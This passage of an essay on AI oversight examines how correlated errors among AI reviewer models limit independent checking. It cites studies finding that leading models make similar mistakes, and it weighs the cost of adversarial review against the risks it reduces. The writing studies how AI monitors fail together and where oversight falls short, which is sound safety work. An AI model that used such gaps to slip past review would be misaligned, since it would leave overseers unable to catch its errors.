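Ten votes from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Votes from three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

Each of the three leading models was wrong about 8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance that a second model is wrong where the first was wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, so the second model would miss about 60% of the first one's errors. If the models' errors were independent, it would miss about 8%.

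A less capable model can be a better check on those errors. The open models were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. By a similar calculation, an open model would repeat roughly 45% of a leading model's errors instead of 60%. It would also flag about a third of the correct answers, so someone would have to sort through many false alarms. Knight and Leveson's least reliable program had the same advantage and drawback.

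Separate reviewers can fail together just because some questions are harder than others, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the open models found each question, the correlation among leading models on the main set of questions hardly changed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that difficulty explains little of why better models make more similar mistakes. It raises the concern that people will rely more on AI reviewers just as the remaining errors become harder for people to spot.

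A different kind of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. These correlations are less worrying than they sound, because the paper measures each error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. Two models that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

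Companies can reduce the overlap in what AI reviewers miss by giving them different methods as well as different models. One AI could read the code while another tries to break the running program, and neither would need to see the other's conclusions. People would still have to check a sample of what the reviewers passed, as well as what they flagged, to find the flaws that all of them missed.

### Why a partial copy may still be worth its cost

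A review can be useful without proving that a model is safe. One demonstrated failure can justify delaying a release, even if a thousand successful tests would prove little. Reviewers can also concentrate on the software around the model, where the shuttle's methods apply most directly. A company that secures its test environments properly will be safer even if its models remain hard to understand.

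Adversarial review could cost little compared with the losses it might prevent. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on a model and $30 million on adversarial review, about the same share as NASA spent on the shuttle's outside review, and that the model has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. If the reviewers prevent one such accident in five, they reduce the chance to 1.6% and the expected loss by $40 million, which is more than the review costs. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a review can be worthwhile even if it misses most of the serious problems.

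The company can lose this benefit if a clean review makes its managers confident enough to take more risks. If those risks raise the remaining 1.6% chance of an accident by a quarter, the chance is 2% again, and the company has spent $30 million without becoming any safer. Reviewers therefore need to report what they didn't test and how much they could have missed, as well as the faults they found.

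Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when nobody can show a system is as safe as required, the choice is to use it with limited confidence, accept a less demanding requirement, or not use it. They thought society should openly decide how much risk to accept, rather than let engineers claim more than their evidence supports. They also wanted engineers to favour designs that are easier to check. For an AI company, this could mean limiting what a model can do without permission, since a review team can test those limits even when it can't predict the model's behaviour.
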